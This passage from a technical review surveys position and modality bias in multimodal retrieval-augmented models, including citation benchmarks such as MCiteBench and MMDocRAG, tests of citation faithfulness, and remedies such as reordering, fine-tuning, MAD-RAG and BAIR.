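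A description can also differ from its image in content. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, avoided this problem by replacing text documents with screenshots of the same words. CLIP, a widely used model that turns text and images into comparable vectors, scored 22 with all text, 2 with 99% screenshots and 36 with all screenshots. At 99%, the few remaining text documents ranked highest whether or not they were relevant. The researchers simulated this bias by setting every screenshot's similarity to zero, and the scores followed nearly the same curve as the share of screenshots changed.

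Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a gap between where CLIP places text vectors and image vectors, which favours documents in the same form as the query. Sun and colleagues describe it as a preference for text. Results from text queries are consistent with both explanations. In KB-VQA, however, the query includes a picture, so a retriever that favours the query's form might rank images too high instead. Repeating the test with image queries would distinguish between the two explanations.

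To correct the bias, Li and colleagues subtract the average text vector from every text vector and the average image vector from every image vector, which removes any constant gap between the two types. In tests by Sun and colleagues, this raised CLIP-ViT-L's mixed score from 9.2 to 36.0 and left its image-only score almost unchanged. It recovered 69% of that model's loss but only 36% of SigLIP2's, so a constant gap explains more of the problem in some retrievers than in others.

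Sun and colleagues also trained retrievers to treat all three forms of a document as equally correct. If ρ is the total probability that the retriever gives to the three correct forms, and r(m) is the share of it that goes to form m, the training loss for each question is

−log ρ + Σ (1/3) log [(1/3) / r(m)] + log 3.

The first term of the joint loss pushes correct documents above wrong ones. The second term is zero when the three forms share the probability equally, and rises to 0.93 if text takes 90% and the other two take 5% each. Training with this loss on balanced data raised Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B's mixed score from 40.1 to 73.9, and its image-only score rose slightly too. Training on the same data without the joint loss gave a mixed score of 66.4, so the data produced most of the gain.

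### Position inside a single item

A retriever can also favour certain positions within an item. In *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, Wu and Albreiki (2026) cut photograph captions into six segments and replaced all but one with padding. They placed the remaining segment in each of the six positions and counted how often the caption's own photograph ranked first in the results.

Each caption segment was most effective for retrieval when placed first. With Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for long captions, the original opening segment retrieved the right photograph 58.1% of the time when it came first and 27.8% when it came last. TULIP, which uses rotary position encoding, was far more sensitive to position. Moving the opening segment back two positions cut TULIP's rate from 66% to 6.5% and lowered Long-CLIP's by about 10 points.

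Wu and Albreiki found a similar trend when they replaced the padding with meaningless filler text. This suggests that the trend does not arise only because padding normally follows a caption, which makes text after padding unfamiliar to the model. Captions also tend to begin with the main subject, which could teach a model to favour the opening. When Wu and Albreiki retrained Long-CLIP on captions with shuffled sentences, the drop from first to last position shrank from 30.3 points to 19.9, so the usual order of captions explains about a third of the bias in this test.

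In the image tests, one of seven segments was kept and the rest were filled with a uniform colour. Long-CLIP did best with most segments at the beginning or end of the image, and the beginning had the stronger effect. SigLIP mainly favoured the beginning. This is surprising, because the centre of a photograph usually carries the most information. Training on image-text pairs seems to contribute to the bias. A ResNet-50 network trained only to classify images was about equally accurate wherever the segment was, while the same type of network inside CLIP did better with segments at either end.

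Unlike a reader's bias over slots, this bias depends on where a fact appears within its item, because the retriever encodes each item separately, before there is any list. It affects the item's rank. The two biases can compound. If a passage about Dresden's station names the operator only in its last sentence, its vector may reflect that fact weakly. The passage then ranks lower, and a reader that favours slot 0 makes less use of it. Wu and Albreiki tested CLIP-type models on captions and photographs, so the size of the effect for Wikipedia passages and newer retrievers remains unknown.

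### Scoring citations

*MCiteBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs cite the right evidence. Its 3,000 questions come from 1,749 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Reviewers asked 2,000 of them, and the authors' replies point to the passage, figure or table that answers them. GPT-4o wrote the other 1,000, which are about simple facts. Each prompt contains five items, including the gold evidence and distractors from the same paper, and the model has to answer with citations.

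The main measure, Source F1, compares the set of cited items C with the set of gold items G:

precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|, recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the gold items are a passage and a figure, and the model cites the figure and two distractors. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4.

The models in the original test date from 2024. GPT-4o had a Source F1 of 85.7% on simple facts but 56.8% on reviewers' questions with one gold item. Its citations were still usually relevant to what it wrote. On the same reviewers' questions, it scored 84.2% when a judge model checked whether the cited items supported each sentence.

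Hu and colleagues compared text with visual evidence using a simpler task in which the model had to pick the most helpful of the five items. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Model | Gold item is text | Gold item is a figure | Gold item is a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55% | 40% | 38% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 65% | 37% | 42% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 71% | 50% | 57% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72% | 51% | 50% |
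| GPT-4o mini | 61% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 52% | 55% |

Every model did better with text, by 13 to 28 points, but each kind of evidence has its own questions, and those about figures and tables may be harder. The labels also differ in the full citation task, where models cite text by a number in brackets and figures by the number in their captions. Hu and colleagues call the performance gap a modality bias, but the comparison doesn't separate a bias from difficulty in reading figures.

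Newer results show no such simple pattern. In *MultAttnAttrib*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B questions from MCiteBench together with an answer, and asked it to find the supporting evidence. Its F1 was lower for images than for text (0.48 against 0.62) because it cited many wrong images, which reduced its precision (0.35 against 0.61). But its recall was higher for images (0.79 against 0.64), so it was not neglecting them.

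On Tran and colleagues' own benchmark of long documents, whether text or images scored higher depended on retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored 0.60 for text and 0.73 for images when it received the whole document, but 0.81 for text and 0.76 for images when a retriever first selected five sources. The text and image scores aren't directly comparable, because a text quotation loses points for being too long or too short, while an image citation only has to name the right image.

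### The same fact in a passage and a figure

Scores like these count only one source as correct for each fact, but Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *One Fact, Many Places* that a fact often has several. In one of their examples, the question is what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the source, but the same figure, 92%, also appears in that page's text and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model that cites any of these other copies gives the user valid evidence but gets no credit.

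Yuan and colleagues used MMDocRAG to measure the effect. Dong, Chang and colleagues introduce this benchmark in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering*. In the version Yuan's team used, each prompt has ten passages and five images from a long document. The team annotated 200 questions and rescored the published answers of 91 systems. In 28% of the usable questions, an item outside the gold set supplied a required fact by itself.

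Of the gold items the original scoring counted as missed, 29.3% contained facts that a cited copy already covered. Another 31.0%, such as table captions, stated no required fact. Only about 40% were omissions of needed evidence. Of the citations the original scoring marked as wrong, 11.4% were exact copies of a gold fact. At least 63% of the valid citations outside the gold set crossed modalities, with an image restating a gold passage or a passage restating a gold image.

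The correction gives credit for a missed gold item if the cited items cover its facts. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, it reversed 11.4% of the pairwise rankings. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but some others moved a long way:

| System | Original F1 | Corrected F1 | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with images | 0.736 | 0.790 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with images | 0.646 | 0.697 | 9 | 19 |
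| GPT-4.1 mini, with images | 0.645 | 0.695 | 10 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned, text only | 0.629 | 0.765 | 20 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, text only | 0.608 | 0.708 | 30 | 9 |

The original scoring favored systems that cited every copy of a fact. If a chart and a sentence state the same fact and both are gold, a system that cites only the chart has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 of 0.67, while a system that cites both has an F1 of 1. After the correction, both systems have an F1 of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini cited about five items per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models cited two or fewer.

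The correction also reduced the advantage of giving GPT-4.1 the images themselves rather than text in their place, from 5.4 points to 3.2.

A language model, Claude, made the annotations, which is a reason for caution. Two people checked 30 of the MMDocRAG questions. They confirmed 13 of the 15 that Claude marked as containing copies, and found copies in 2 of the 15 it marked as having none. Correcting these errors changed no system's F1 by more than 0.003. The size of the reshuffling is less certain, because two smaller judge models produced reversals of only 2.9% and 8.6%.

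The same problem could affect MCiteBench, which Yuan and colleagues did not examine. Its distractors come from the same paper as the evidence, and papers commonly repeat a table's main numbers in prose. A model that cites that prose would seem to have failed on visual evidence. However, the distractors are chosen at random, so repeated numbers are probably rarer among them than in a list that a retriever chose for relevance.

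### What a citation shows about use

Citation counts can reveal a preference for text or images only if the model could have cited either for the same fact. A system that cites ten passages for every image may have retrieved ten times as many passages. A better test would use questions whose required fact appears in both a passage and an image in the prompt, swap the order of the two, and count how often the model cites each. MMDocRAG contains suitable material, since more than one item supports a required fact in 52% of the annotated questions. This test would still show only which form the model cites, which may differ from the form it used to answer.

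*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes correct citations, where the source supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the model used the source to produce the claim. A model that remembers an answer and then cites a passage that happens to confirm it has given a correct but unfaithful citation. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which tests questions about video and audio, reports that stronger models often answer correctly from memory and invent supporting citations.

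Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether citations are faithful. A text model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then took four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to the end of a passage not cited for that sentence, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still in the prompt.

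The citation moved to the planted passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. Without the planted words, the rate is zero by design, because the prompt and therefore the answer would be unchanged. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which introduced the method, found a rate of 12% (116 of 936 cases) when it planted the statement in random documents.

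These results show that matching words can attract a citation, but they don't measure the overall share of unfaithful citations. The planted words offer some apparent support for the claim, so a few of the citations that moved to the altered passage may reflect real use of it. A citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful, because the model could have produced the answer from its training alone.

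Removing the cited item doesn't reliably show whether the model used it either. When Yuan and colleagues covered the gold region in document pages that also contained a copy of the fact, GPT-6.1 Sol kept 94% of its correct answers. It kept 53% when they covered every copy they had found. Many answers therefore depended on the fact but not on any single place that stated it. If a chart and a sentence both give the number, covering one or both can't show which of them the model read.

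Methods that trace an answer through the model's internal computations could help, but they can themselves favour text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a model that correctly counted two dogs in a picture. When two existing methods ranked tokens by their contribution to the answer, neither put any part of the picture in its top ten. Many of the top ten tokens were punctuation or the letters of the answer options.

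A more direct test would change the number in either the chart or the sentence and leave the other unchanged. If the answer matched the altered chart but cited the sentence, the citation would be unfaithful. However, the change would create a conflict that was not in the original prompt, so the result might not apply when the two sources agree.

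## Trials of reordering, instructions and further training

A remedy for position or modality bias should shrink the gap between matched conditions without lowering accuracy or reversing the bias. Suppose a reader scores 60% with the gold passage first and 40% with it last. A remedy that brings both scores to 40% closes the gap but makes the reader worse, and one that changes them to 40% and 60% reverses the bias. A successful remedy would give something like 60% and 58%.

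### Changing the retrieved list

The easiest remedies change the list without changing the reader model. Liu, Gu and colleagues tried three of them with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and none reliably raised accuracy.

The first was a standard method of diversifying the list, maximal marginal relevance. It picks passages one at a time and scores each candidate by

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to a passage already picked).

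A lower λ gives a more varied list. The researchers tried three values of λ with lists of five and ten InfoSeek passages. The best of the six combinations gained 1.0 point, and all six intervals included zero. A larger gain was unlikely because diversification never changes slot 0, where these readers are most sensitive. Whatever the value of λ, the first pick is the passage most similar to the question.

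The second remedy reversed the order of the nine distractors and kept the gold passage last. Accuracy rose by 2.4 points on InfoSeek (interval −0.6 to 5.7) and fell by 3.2 on E-VQA (−6.6 to 0.0). After the reversal, the first passage was a different distractor, but still a wrong passage. The number of errors in which the reader copied from a distractor fell from 199 to 190 on InfoSeek and rose from 213 to 217 on E-VQA. The researchers did not try the milder change of moving only the top-ranked distractor out of slot 0.

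The third trial imitated an ideal reranker, a component that reorders the retriever's results before they reach the reader. It used the 254 InfoSeek questions whose gold passage was already in the top ten. Accuracy was 47.6% with the gold passage at its original rank, 50.8% with it moved to the front and 42.1% with it moved to the end. The 3.15-point gain from moving it to the front is not statistically clear, because its interval, from −0.39 to 6.69, includes zero.

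The gain is small partly because an ideal reranker changes nothing when the retriever has already put the gold passage first. Suppose accuracy depends only on whether the gold passage is first, and the retriever puts it there in a share h of these questions. Then

47.64 = h × 50.79 + (1 − h) × 42.13,

which gives h = 0.64. A share of that size is plausible. In tests by Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *BERAG*, another version of the same retriever ranked the gold passage first for 39.5% of E-VQA questions and in the top ten for 68.0%. It was therefore first in 58% of the top-ten lists that contained it.

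This trial doesn't rule out trained rerankers, as Liu, Gu and colleagues acknowledge. It only rearranged the ten passages the reader would have received anyway, while a reranker that scores all 50 candidates can also bring in gold passages from further down. For 100 of the 496 InfoSeek questions, the gold passage was among the 50 candidates but outside the top ten. With the retriever's own top ten, the reader scored 29.8% on InfoSeek and 43.0% on E-VQA. With a gold passage guaranteed in slot 0, it scored 45.2% and 63.2%. No reranker could recover the whole difference, because some gold passages were not among the candidates. But there is more to gain than 3.15 points, so the paper's advice to move investment from retrieval to the reader goes further than its trials support.

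Their advice on training rerankers is better founded. They suggest rewarding a reranker only for putting the gold passage first, rather than anywhere in the top k. Better ranking overall may not put the gold passage first more often. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) tested rerankers on the top 16 results of an embedding retriever. A trained reranker with 2 billion parameters raised NDCG@5 on document pages from 79.2 to 82.7. But on natural images it put the right item first 74.5% of the time, slightly less often than the retriever alone (74.9%). The 8-billion-parameter version reached about 78%. The tests measured only ranking, so they don't show how much a reader model would gain.

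Two text-only studies suggest that always putting the right document first would not be enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, kept the gold document first in lists of five and found that answers still varied substantially with the order of the other four. *Rank4Gen* (2026) found that a selection and order that suited one model could work badly for another, and it trains its ranker on each model's preferences. A reranker built for the first slot may therefore need retraining when the answering model changes.

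### Training the reader to ignore order

Liu, Gu and colleagues also recommend training VLMs on lists in which the gold passage appears in every position. Ordinary training on retrieved lists does not seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on questions with the retriever's top five passages, then added preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They tested for position bias on 256 E-VQA questions, moving the gold passage between five bands of slots in a list of 20. The original model did badly when the gold passage was in slots 4 to 11, and neither kind of training corrected this.

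But the reader may have learned from its training lists to rely on the first slot. On the test questions, the gold passage came first in 65% of the top-five lists that contained it. If the training lists were similar, the trial gives little evidence about what happens when gold passages are spread evenly across the slots.

The evidence for changing document order comes mainly from work on text. *OpenDecoder* (2026) reports that shuffling documents during training reduces position bias, and that even reversing them worked better than keeping the retriever's order. Its prompts put the question after the documents, so reversal places the top-ranked document next to the question. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also randomizes the order to prevent position bias, but its prompts contain at most three documents.

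*Doc-REFRAG* (2026), which works on multimodal documents, did the opposite and got better results by placing the key chunk at the start of the training sequence. The paper argues that this creates no bias when the model is used, because a separate selector then chooses chunks by their content. But the model that writes the answer could still have learned to expect the key chunk first. Moving the chunk at test time would show whether it did. No one seems to have reported the most direct trial, which would train a VLM with gold passages equally often in every slot and then apply the paired KB-VQA test.

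Chen and colleagues remove the order altogether. Their reader processes each passage separately, together with the picture and the question, and mixes the resulting predictions:

P(next token) = Σ w(k) × P(next token | picture, question, passage k, answer so far).

The weights w(k) sum to one and start from a learned estimate of each passage's relevance. After each token, the system multiplies every weight by the token's probability with that passage, then rescales the weights. Suppose two passages, one about Dresden's station and one about Munich's, each start with a weight of 0.5. If the first token of the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the Dresden passage and 0.1 with the Munich passage, its probability under the mixture is 0.45. The Dresden passage's weight then rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45 = 0.89.

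A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the position gap is zero by design. Accuracy could still have fallen, but it rose. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with this method for Qwen3-VL-8B, with all figures in per cent:

| Benchmark | Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-VQA | Recall@k | 39.5 | 60.6 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 84.4 |
| | Score, passages in one list | 51.2 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
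| | Score, passages read separately | 50.6 | 63.4 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| InfoSeek | Recall@k | 38.4 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 75.1 | 79.7 |
| | Score, passages in one list | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| | Score, passages read separately | 38.4 | 44.3 | 44.7 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

On E-VQA, the separate reader kept improving as the list grew. On InfoSeek, it peaked at ten passages although recall continued to rise, so distractors can hurt its performance even when their position has no effect.

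This is the strongest result against position bias on KB-VQA, because it meets the standard on both the gap and accuracy. Models must be trained to use the method, since untrained models perform poorly with it. The reader also processes each passage separately, which could reduce accuracy when an answer depends on comparing passages, but Chen and colleagues report good results on SlideVQA, where questions can require several pieces of evidence. The design does not rule out modality bias, because the learned weights could still favour either passages or images in a list that contains both.

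### Asking for balance

The simplest remedy for modality bias is an instruction. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim added a system prompt telling the model to consider the text and image jointly, then repeated the two-passage test on ConflictQA. They later tried three other remedies on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the image-over-text gap, G, before and after each remedy. The last two columns give the leans towards images and towards the last source, calculated from the two orders as before.

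| Remedy | Model | G, image first | G, image last | Lean towards images | Lean towards the last source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | 1.80 → 71.26 | 63.37 → 80.49 | 32.6 → 75.9 | 30.8 → 4.6 |
| Instruction | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.97 → −17.54 | 73.82 → 45.69 | 2.4 → 14.1 | 71.4 → 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.97 → −67.07 | 73.82 → 52.04 | 2.4 → −7.5 | 71.4 → 59.6 |
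| Preference optimisation | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.89 → −88.08 | 68.47 → 65.57 | −0.2 → −11.3 | 68.7 → 76.8 |
| Steering, strongest setting | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −38.64 → −86.96 | 77.77 → 60.00 | 19.6 → −13.5 | 58.2 → 73.5 |

The instruction made GPT-5.4 strongly favour the image in both orders, and its preference depended much less on order. The instruction therefore largely replaced a position bias with a modality bias. This fails the standard, but the gap alone does not show that the type of bias changed.

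Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting is insufficient and that fine-tuning is the most effective of their remedies. In their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the instruction worked better than fine-tuning. It brought G closer to zero in both orders and cut the bias towards the last source by more than half, while fine-tuning cut that bias by about a sixth. But the same instruction that helped one model made another more biased, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

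Instructions to favour one source have also had small effects. When Deng and colleagues told models to focus on the picture, accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 34.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 50.8% to 54.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. With irrelevant text, accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both models.

### Training on false images

Lee and colleagues used 2,620 examples for supervised fine-tuning. In 1,834, an image showed an NQ-SWAP passage containing a false answer, and the model had to give the true one. The other 786 paired an image with a claim that contradicted it. The preference trial used 1,834 pairs from NQ-SWAP, with the true answer preferred over the false one in the image.

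Fine-tuning reduced the image preference when the image came last (G fell from 73.82 to 52.04) but barely changed the text preference when the image came first. Preference optimisation strengthened that text preference (G went from −68.89 to −88.08). Small changes in the table mean little, because G for the untrained model with the image last was 73.82 in one comparison and 68.47 in the other, but these two changes are much larger than that difference.

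The result was probably one-sided because the image was always wrong in the preference data, so the model could improve its score by giving images less weight. A fairer trial would include equal numbers of false texts and false images, in both orders.

Steering has a similar problem. The researchers averaged the model's internal representations when it followed the text, subtracted the average when it followed the image, and added the resulting vector in layers 20 to 23 while the model answered. They calculated a separate vector for each order, but both pushed the model towards the text. The model already favoured the text when the image came first, so successful steering would have widened the gap. The order of the sources is available to the system, so it could steer towards the image when the image comes first.

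The raw rates are more informative than the gap, because a model can have a gap of zero and still answer wrongly. In the two-passage test, the model's own belief was right and both passages were false, so the best response was to follow neither. Fine-tuning lowered the share of cases in which the model followed the false image from 43.8% to 33.5%, averaged over the two orders.

In the tests with a single passage, fine-tuning also made the model somewhat more selective. It followed false images less often (83.3%, down from 92.9%) and true images slightly more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%). The rates for text, calculated from the gaps, fell from about 88% to 83% for false passages and rose from about 75% to 82% for true ones. The training therefore did more than shift trust from images to text, but the model still followed false images about as often as true ones.

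### Training on true, false and irrelevant text

Deng and colleagues used more balanced data and got larger gains. They fine-tuned two models on only 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only questions, questions with a picture alone, and questions with a picture and a true, false or irrelevant text. On separate VQAv2 questions, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Picture alone | With true text | With false text | With irrelevant text |
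|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% → 77.5% | 92.3% → 87.6% | 28.7% → 71.3% | 79.4% → 77.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% → 84.2% | 92.8% → 87.0% | 50.8% → 82.7% | 83.7% → 84.0% |

The difference between results with true and false text shrank from 64 points to 16 in LLaVA-NeXT and from 42 to 4 in Qwen2-VL. But the models lost about 5 or 6 points with true text, so this remedy doesn't fully meet the standard either. If every text is either true or false, the gains outweigh the losses once more than about 10% of texts are false for LLaVA-NeXT, or about 15% for Qwen2-VL.

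The improvement carried over unevenly to other material. Average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose by 26 points for LLaVA-NeXT on web-page brands, but by less than 1 point on mathematical problems with figures. Without the text-only examples, the models could start rejecting text indiscriminately.

That risk is greater in KB-VQA, where the answer is usually in the passage, not the picture. Testing the fine-tuned models on InfoSeek with both gold passages and distractors would show how much fine-tuning hurts performance.

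### Rewarding matched versions together

*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model on four matched versions of each question. In the first, the image and text both give the right answer. In the second, only the image does, and in the third, only the text does. In the fourth, both are wrong and the model should decline to answer.

Ordinary training scores each version separately, so a model that always follows the text still gets a full score on the first version and the one where only the text is right. Jiang and colleagues add a reward for the whole set, which has three parts. The model gets 0.4 for answering all three answerable versions correctly, 0.3 for following the right source in each, and 0.3 for answering those three and declining the fourth. A model that always follows the text gets nothing from the first part, because it fails when only the image is right.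 A further term gives extra weight to the version on which the model does worst.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 627 sets of questions and tested it on 283 others. When only the image was right, it scored 48.1%, compared with 43.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. This 4.3-point gain is modest, since each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Accuracy was already high when only the text was right, so much of the imbalance remained. On a separate test of modality bias, the trained model had the smallest difference between following images and following text of the models compared. Of the 627 training sets, 394 came from other questions in the same benchmark as the conflict test, so that test was not entirely new to the model.

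Rewards for handling conflicts can also teach shortcuts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that combining misleading text with simple rewards for faithful reasoning sometimes led models to rely on helpful-looking captions instead of reconciling the evidence. Matched sets reduce the reward for relying on captions, because a caption that helps in one version misleads in another. Adding copies with the image and text in the opposite order would also discourage position bias, since the model would have to answer correctly in both orders to earn the full reward.

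## Trials that change the model's attention or decoding

Four proposed methods change how a model computes an answer without changing its weights. MAD-RAG and BAIR aim to prevent recorruption by strengthening attention to the image. SoFA evens out attention among several images, and DOCD combines predictions from two prompt orders. All four usually raise accuracy. The best evidence of reduced bias is for SoFA, but it comes from tests on sets of images rather than retrieved items.

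### MAD-RAG: asking the question twice

Zhao and colleagues start from a prompt that contains the image, then the question, then the retrieved text. Because of the causal mask, the question's tokens can't draw on that text, so MAD-RAG repeats the question:

image, question (first copy), retrieved text, question (second copy).

The first copy can draw on the image but not on the retrieved text, while the second can draw on both. In every layer, the method then mixes the outputs O that the two copies get from the attention step:

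new O(second copy) = α × O(first copy) + (1 − α) × O(second copy).

In the experiments, α is 0.5. If the first copy gives 60% of its attention to the image, and the second gives 20% to the image and 70% to the retrieved text, then after mixing the image has an effective weight of 40% and the text 35%. This approach is the reverse of ALFAR's.

The table shows accuracy with ordinary retrieval and with MAD-RAG for six of the eleven models tested, using passages marked as relevant.

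| Model | OK-VQA | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.5% → 70.2% | 53.9% → 63.1% | 44.0% → 50.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 66.8% → 71.3% | 61.2% → 69.1% | 46.3% → 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 62.2% → 66.4% | 75.6% → 80.1% | 51.4% → 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8% → 64.9% | 82.2% → 83.3% | 45.7% → 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.8% → 70.7% | 83.5% → 86.1% | 49.5% → 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0% → 69.2% | 77.6% → 84.0% | 52.7% → 55.9% |

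Accuracy rose in all 33 combinations of model and benchmark. To find out how much of this came from the mixing, Zhao and colleagues also tested the prompt changes alone on OK-VQA:

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question before the text | 65.46% | 63.80% |
| Question after the text | 68.17% | 61.92% |
| Question in both places | 69.65% | 63.85% |
| Question in both places, with mixing | 70.22% | 64.91% |

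Repeating the question accounts for 4.2 of the 4.8 points gained in LLaVA, but almost none of the gain in Qwen. Mixing adds 0.57 points in LLaVA and 1.06 in Qwen, or about 29 and 53 of the 5,046 test questions. The comparison covers only OK-VQA, so the source of LLaVA's larger gain on E-VQA is unknown. Repeating the question requires no access to the model's internals, so a developer can easily try it first.

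The InfoSeek result for LLaVA-1.5-7B in the main table seems to compare three passages with ordinary retrieval against one with MAD-RAG. A fuller test on the same model allows a fairer comparison:

| Passages | Marked as relevant | Found by a CLIP retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.3% → 50.2% | 24.2% → 27.3% |
| 3 | 44.0% → 51.1% | 15.7% → 22.8% |
| 5 | 40.5% → 52.0% | 9.9% → 21.2% |

MAD-RAG more than doubled accuracy when the model received five passages from the retriever. Accuracy was still 6 points lower than with one retrieved passage, so the method reduced but did not eliminate the harm from poor passages.

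### Recovered and newly broken answers

Zhao and colleagues report that MAD-RAG corrects up to 74.68% of failures caused by retrieval, with the highest rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B's recorrupted answers on OK-VQA. The rate was 70.18% on E-VQA and 44.44% on InfoSeek.

These rates alone don't show that a method helps. They are measured on questions chosen because ordinary retrieval got them wrong, so its score on them is zero and any change to the model can only raise it. Suppose ordinary retrieval gets 650 of 1,000 questions right, and 60 of its errors are recorruptions. A method that corrects 45 of those 60 has a recovery rate of 75%, but if it also makes 50 of the 650 right answers wrong and changes nothing else, accuracy falls from 65.0% to 64.5%.

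Jung and Wang got a similar result with LongLLMLingua, which shortens retrieved text by removing the parts it scores as least informative. On the pronoun task, it restored 41.8% of DeepSeek-VL-7B's recorrupted answers, but the model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.8%.

MAD-RAG raised overall accuracy, so it fixed more answers than it broke. Zhao and colleagues examined some of the broken answers and found that the model had often attended to the wrong part of the image even without retrieved text. In those cases, mixing brought back the poor attention and disrupted an answer the model had taken correctly from the passage.

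Recovered recorruptions also can't explain the whole gain on InfoSeek. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 8.0% of the questions correctly without text, so recovering 44.4% of its recorruptions could add at most 3.6 points. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points, so at least 2.6 came from questions the model had got wrong both with and without text. One possible reason is that a second copy of the question, placed after the passages, helps the model find the relevant fact in them.

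### BAIR: restoring attention to the image

BAIR first runs the model without retrieved text and records its visual attention mass, M*, and sharpness, S*. It then runs the full prompt and adjusts the last prompt token's attention scores in every layer and head before the model converts them into weights. It makes this adjustment only when predicting the first answer token.

The first adjustment restores sharpness. BAIR rescales the image tokens' scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, giving each token a value z. It then calculates

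new image score = T × z × sigmoid(z),

where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. This keeps high scores nearly intact and pushes low ones towards zero. A larger T concentrates attention on fewer image tokens, and BAIR searches for the T that brings sharpness back to S*.

The second adjustment restores the mass by adding the same amount to every image score:

shift = log [M* / (1 − M*)] + log Σ exp(text scores) − log Σ exp(image scores).

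Suppose the image received 40% of the attention without retrieved text. With the text added, the exponentiated scores sum to 6 for the text and 2 for the image, so the image gets 25%. The shift added to each image score is then log 2, which doubles the image's sum to 4 and restores its share to 40%. Attention within the image stays equally sharp because every image score rises by the same amount.

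The setting α(v) controls how far the scores move from their old values to the restored ones. A value of 0 changes nothing, 1 restores them fully, and a higher value overshoots. On chest X-rays, 0.5 worked best.

The last adjustment penalizes the ends of the text if they receive unusually high scores. BAIR subtracts the average score of the whole text from the average of its first fifth, and calls the result λ(start), or zero if it is negative. It calculates λ(end) from the last fifth in the same way. Token j of L then loses

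λ(start) × max(0, 1 − 2j/L)² + λ(end) × max(0, 2j/L − 1)².

If λ(end) is 0.5, the last token's score falls by 0.5, which cuts its weight by 39% before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The score of a token three quarters of the way through falls by 0.125, which cuts its weight by 12%.

This penalty does not depend on which text is relevant. In the X-ray test, the patient's own report was always in the middle, so penalizing the ends could only favour it. A good retriever tends to put the gold passage first, where the same penalty could do harm.

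Jung and Wang compared BAIR with MAD-RAG on their three datasets: IU-Chest (X-rays), FACET (pronouns) and NWPU-RESISC45 (satellite images). The last two columns compare ordinary retrieval with BAIR, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Dataset | No text | Ordinary retrieval | MAD-RAG | BAIR | Correction rate | Degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | IU-Chest | 63.76 | 66.33 | 68.03 | 68.31 | 28.0 → 24.3 | 13.6 → 8.4 |
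| CheXagent-8B | IU-Chest | 65.51 | 64.56 | 64.79 | 66.17 | 15.9 → 12.4 | 10.4 → 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | FACET | 84.91 | 84.34 | 84.41 | 88.56 | 26.6 → 50.3 | 5.4 → 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | FACET | 90.24 | 90.89 | 90.86 | 91.02 | 31.1 → 31.0 | 2.6 → 2.5 |
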